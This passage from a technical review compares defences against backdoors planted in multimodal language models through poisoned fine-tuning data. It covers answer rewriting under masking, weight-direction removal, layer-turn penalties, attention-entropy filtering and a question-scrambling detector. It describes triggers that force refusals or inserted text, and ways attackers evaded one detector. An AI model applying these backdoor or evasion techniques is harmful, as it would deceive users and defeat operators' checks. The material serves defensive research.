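The defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so DiSP has the backdoored model answer every training question again with the most salient visual tokens masked. DiSP then replaces the old answer with the new one and keeps the original, unmasked image. If a photograph of a dog with the black patch was paired with a refusal, the new example should pair the same patched photograph with an ordinary description.

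Wan and colleagues then fine-tune the backdoored model on the rewritten set. On LLaDA-V, they had planted the refusal and the inserted string over 20 epochs, or passes through 1,000 examples. The repair took two epochs, or about 63 updates of 32 examples each. Both stages changed only the projector.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. "Perfect filtering" means the researchers removed every poisoned example themselves and fine-tuned on the rest. Pruning sets the 30% of weights with the smallest values to zero.

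| Model and attacker's goal | Backdoored | Perfect filtering | Pruning | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, refusal | 98.5 | 95.0 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaDA-V, inserted string | 92.5 | 74.5 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaDA-V, dog called a boat | 94.5 | 78.5 | 39.0 | 0.5 |
| LaViDa, refusal | 93.5 | 59.5 | 90.0 | 1.5 |
| LaViDa, inserted string | 93.5 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| LaViDa, dog called a boat | 90.0 | 26.0 | 92.0 | 1.0 |

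The DiSP column reports results for repaired models that receive the whole image, so it measures the combined effect of masking and fine-tuning. These models scored between 0.3 points lower and 1.9 points higher on MMMU than the backdoored models.

The repair depends on good masks. When Wan and colleagues let the model rewrite the answers without masks, or with random ones, ASR stayed at 88% or more for all three goals. Without masks, this is expected, because the model gives the attacker's answer on triggered images, so the new training set is as poisoned as the old one. Random masks probably fail because, as noted earlier, they leave part of the trigger visible on most images.

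DiSP also replaces the answers of clean examples, which could be a serious drawback outside these tests. Wan and colleagues had already replaced the original answers in their training sets with text generated by LLaDA-V, so little was lost when a similar model rewrote them. But if a hospital's training set contained radiologists' findings, DiSP would replace them with the findings of a backdoored model that couldn't see the most influential 30% of each scan, and the repaired model would learn the backdoored model's mistakes. MMMU scores wouldn't show this loss, and Wan and colleagues don't test DiSP on expert-written answers.

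### Why removing the poison left the backdoor in place

Even when perfect filtering left no poisoned examples in the training data, the trigger still worked on 74.5% to 95% of images in LLaDA-V.

The likely reason is that training continued from the backdoored weights. Wan and colleagues don't say which weights this baseline started from, but clean data wouldn't teach a model trained from the released weights to link the patch to a refusal, and their clean reference model has an ASR of zero. The comparison therefore shows that clean examples are slow to erase an existing backdoor, but not that filtering fails when the defender can restart from clean weights.

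Training on clean examples repairs the model slowly because there is little to correct. For each word of the right answer, training raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A backdoored model usually answers well on a clean image, so p might be 0.95. The increase is then proportional to 0.05, and the trigger isn't involved. On a triggered image paired with a normal answer, p may be 0.01, so the increase is proportional to 0.99, about 20 times as large. This update also directly changes how the projector converts the trigger, because the trigger is in the input.

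The poisoning-rate test fits this account. Wan and colleagues planted the inserted string in LLaDA-V at rates from 10% to 50%. ASR generally rose with the rate when they used no defence or another defence, but stayed below 3% with DiSP. The rewritten set has about 100 triggered images with new answers at the 10% rate and about 500 at 50%, so a stronger backdoor comes with more examples that counteract it. Perfect filtering, by contrast, leaves only half of the data to train on at 50%. Pruning came close to DiSP at the 10% rate but fell behind at higher ones.

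Wei and colleagues found the same persistence in autoregressive models. After they fine-tuned backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 clean examples, ASR across the reported settings still averaged 72.7% for image triggers and 99.8% for triggers that included text. Backdoors that caused refusals were especially persistent. On LLaVA, clean fine-tuning cut the ASR of a patch that added malicious text from 90.8% to 9.2%, but a patch that caused refusals still worked 98.8% of the time. Refusal was also the hardest goal to remove from both models in the perfect-filtering results above.

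One possible reason the backdoor survived standard repairs is that they left most of the weight change behind it intact. Yang and colleagues compared the changes that poisoned and clean fine-tuning made to LLaVA's projector. They split each change into its main directions, the patterns of input to which the altered weights respond most. Nearly all the directions matched, but one direction in the poisoned change was almost at right angles to anything in the clean change. Removing it reduced ASR to zero. Clean fine-tuning and three other standard repairs left at least 93% of the strength of the change along such directions.

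### Repairing weights without the training data

Yang and colleagues turned this finding into a repair called OrthoPurify. The defender needs the original released weights and a small number of clean examples. A few steps of fine-tuning on those examples, typically two to 16, show which directions a clean change would take. OrthoPurify marks the directions of the suspect change that lie more than 50 degrees away from them and subtracts those:

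W(repaired) = W(suspect) − ΔW D Dᵀ

ΔW is the difference between the suspect and the released weights, and the columns of D are the marked directions. The subtraction happens once, and it reportedly brought ASR close to zero for six image-trigger attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. The method assumes that the clean examples resemble the task the model was tuned for. If they don't, some directions that the task needs could also look foreign, and OrthoPurify would remove them.

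RACER, the repair by Wei and colleagues, doesn't need the original weights. It uses the earlier observation that a trigger makes the vectors of some tokens turn sharply between layers. For a token with vector h(l) at layer l, the measure is

I = 1 − cos(h(l), h(l+1))

A turn of 20 degrees gives 0.06 and a turn of 60 degrees gives 0.5. RACER averages I separately over the visual tokens and the text tokens. In a single average over 576 visual and 30 text tokens, the text would count for about 5%. RACER then adds the two averages, weighting the text four times as heavily as the image on LLaVA and three times as heavily on the Qwen models. It does this only for the later layers.

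The defender has no trigger to train against, so RACER substitutes a bounded change to the input vectors, chosen over 20 small steps to make the turns as large as possible. It then updates the model to reduce the turns under that change, while an ordinary loss on 100 clean examples preserves normal answers.

Wei and colleagues tested RACER in 36 settings, combining their three models with six attacks and two attack goals. Average ASR fell from 98.6% to 1.1%, and was zero in 32 settings. The three largest failures were all on LLaVA when the goal was to add malicious text. The blended image still worked 20.4% of the time, a trigger word 10.4%, and a patch combined with a trigger word 7.6%.

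The results on text triggers are the strongest argument for this kind of repair, because masking visual tokens does not remove a trigger word. RACER completely removed text backdoors in 11 of the 12 text-only settings.

Applying RACER's repair to models without a backdoor lowered their VQAv2 accuracy by 2.5 to 2.6 points. CleanSight's expected loss from false alarms on LLaVA was about 0.4 points, but the comparison is rough because the two papers used different models and test sets.

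A defender may also find RACER hard to set up. With equal weights for image and text, average ASR for refusals on LLaVA was 83.5%, compared with zero when text was weighted more heavily. Three of the six attacks used only image triggers. Even if the other three always succeeded, the image-only attacks must have averaged at least 67%, so the heavier text weight was needed for image triggers too. This is odd if image triggers mainly disturb the visual tokens. The choice of layers also matters, since applying the penalty to all of them left an average ASR of 44.2% on LLaVA. As with the masking settings, a defender with a new architecture could tune these choices only by planting a test backdoor in a copy of the model. RACER is also untested against an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid sharp turns, a case that Wei and colleagues discuss.

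### Filtering the training data by attention

A team that has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Believe Your Eyes (BYE), the method in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, so the model learns any backdoor it contains. For each training example, BYE then records how the model distributes its attention over the image when producing the first word of the answer.

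BYE summarises this division by the entropy of the attention weights, using the same formula that measured confidence earlier. If attention is spread evenly over 576 tokens, the entropy is ln 576 = 6.4. If four trigger tokens share 80% of it equally and the other tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is about 2.9. BYE keeps the layers in which the training examples fall into two well-separated groups, averages each example's entropy over those layers, and removes the group with low entropy. It then fine-tunes the model again on the remaining examples. BYE needs no clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger.

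The researchers poisoned 10% of each training set with a black square. The table's last column is calculated from the share of poisoned examples that BYE caught. RSVQA contains questions about satellite images.

| Model and dataset | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Poisoned examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 97.32 | 0.05 | 33 of 622 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 87.85 | 0.00 | 136 of 1,000 |
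| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 82.80 | 1.40 | 197 of 1,000 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.90 | 0.00 | 6 of 1,000 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.12 | 8.97 | 13 of 622 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 92.13 | 6.87 | 90 of 1,000 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 76.60 | 12.40 | 180 of 1,000 |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.76 | 7.18 | 2 of 1,000 |

On LLaVA, the backdoor didn't form even though the filter left 136 poisoned examples in the IconQA set, about 1.5% of the filtered data. A defender can't count on that much poison being harmless, because a patch trigger worked with 1% poison in the CleanSight experiments.

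The InternVL results are harder to explain, because two poisoned examples among roughly 9,000 shouldn't produce an ASR of 7%. The second fine-tuning may have continued from the backdoored InternVL weights, which would leave some of the backdoor in place, as it did for Wan and colleagues. However, LLaVA's ASRs of 0% fit better with fine-tuning that started from clean weights.

BYE's tests used only patch triggers. When the researchers scattered several patches in each image, ASR was still only 1.16%, but more than a fifth of the examples BYE removed were clean. A blended trigger may spread attention over the whole image. The entropy of that attention wouldn't be unusually low, so BYE would probably miss many poisoned examples.

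*BYORn*, a 2026 method for autoregressive models, changes answers during fine-tuning instead of deleting examples. It uses a pretrained model to identify training answers that are implausible for the image and question, then replaces them with answers the model generates. Like DiSP, it keeps the triggered images and breaks their link to the attacker's answer, but it changes only the suspicious examples. This test should catch a refusal to a simple question, but it may miss a caption that calls a red traffic light green, which is much more plausible.

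### Detecting triggers by scrambling the question

Trap on Text, by Rong and colleagues, turns the scrambled-question test described earlier into a detector that runs the model twice on each query. The detector treats the input as triggered if the two answers share a long enough phrase and their average entropies differ by less than a threshold.

On ScienceQA and IconQA, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero with LLaVA and at most 0.30% with InternVL, for both patch and blended-image triggers. Clean accuracy hardly changed. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, ASR on ScienceQA with LLaVA was 4.77% for the patch and 1.67% for the blended image.

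These numbers measure detection. A user whose input is flagged gets no answer, whereas PurMM restored most of the correct answers. An attacker who wants the model to refuse therefore partly succeeds even when Trap on Text works perfectly, although the operator learns of the attack.

Rong and colleagues also tried two ways to evade the detector. First, they trained the model to vary the wording of its refusal, so its answers would share fewer phrases. ASR under the defence rose to 3.78% for the patch and 4.54% for the blended image. Second, they added a trigger word to the question. Scrambling the question removes this word, which should change the answer and make the input appear clean. ASR under the defence was 4.46% for the patch and 0.69% for the blended image, but this backdoor was weak even without a defence, at 32.02% and 21.76%. About one in seven of the patch attacks that worked without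 the defence therefore still succeeded with it. A stronger backdoor that needs both triggers would be a better test.

False alarms are the larger uncertainty. Both datasets are multiple-choice, and a single-letter answer can't share a long phrase with another answer. But if a user asks for a description of a photograph and the detector scrambles the request, the model may well still describe the photograph in much the same words, which could cause a false alarm. The entropy check might prevent some of these false alarms, but Rong and colleagues report no tests on captions and no false-alarm rate.

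Rong and colleagues describe the method as suitable for black-box use. It doesn't need the model's weights or attention, but calculating entropy requires the probability of every possible next word. If an interface returns only text, users can run only the phrase comparison.

### What each defender can do

A customer of a closed API can't mask tokens or repair weights, but can send each image twice, once with the real question and once with a nonsense question, and compare the answers. This doubles the cost and is likely to work better for short factual questions than for descriptions. If the answers are suspiciously similar, the customer can pass the image to a person or to a model from another provider, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor. The comparison would miss an attack that changes one word of the answer, because the two answers might not share a fixed phrase.

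A host that has the weights but not the training data has the most options. If the suspect part is an adapter on top of a public model, the host can discard the adapter and lose the customisation. To keep the customisation, the host can start with masking, which takes effect at once. CleanSight needs about 200 clean examples, and PurMM needs none. Repair makes more sense if the host will pass the checkpoint on, or if users write their own questions and could include a trigger word. RACER covers trigger words, while the published tests of OrthoPurify use only image triggers.

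The host has no triggered images, so it can't measure whether a repair worked. Keeping CleanSight's detector on after the repair would therefore be sensible. The detector should use new statistics from clean examples, because the repair may change normal attention. Nobody has tested this combination.

Masking could also give the host the fine-tuning data it lacks. If CleanSight flags inputs in daily use, the host could save those images with the answers the model gave under masking, and later fine-tune the model on the pairs. This would apply DiSP's procedure to live traffic instead of the training set. It is untested, and it could go wrong if most flagged inputs were false alarms or the answers given under masking were poor.

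A team that owns the data and controls the training run should usually retrain from the last weights it trusts. It can filter the data with BYE or use BYORn during training, so that the new model never learns most of the poison. DiSP is more useful when no trusted starting point exists or a full run is too expensive to repeat. Wan and colleagues' full run was only 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, so starting over would have taken very little compute.
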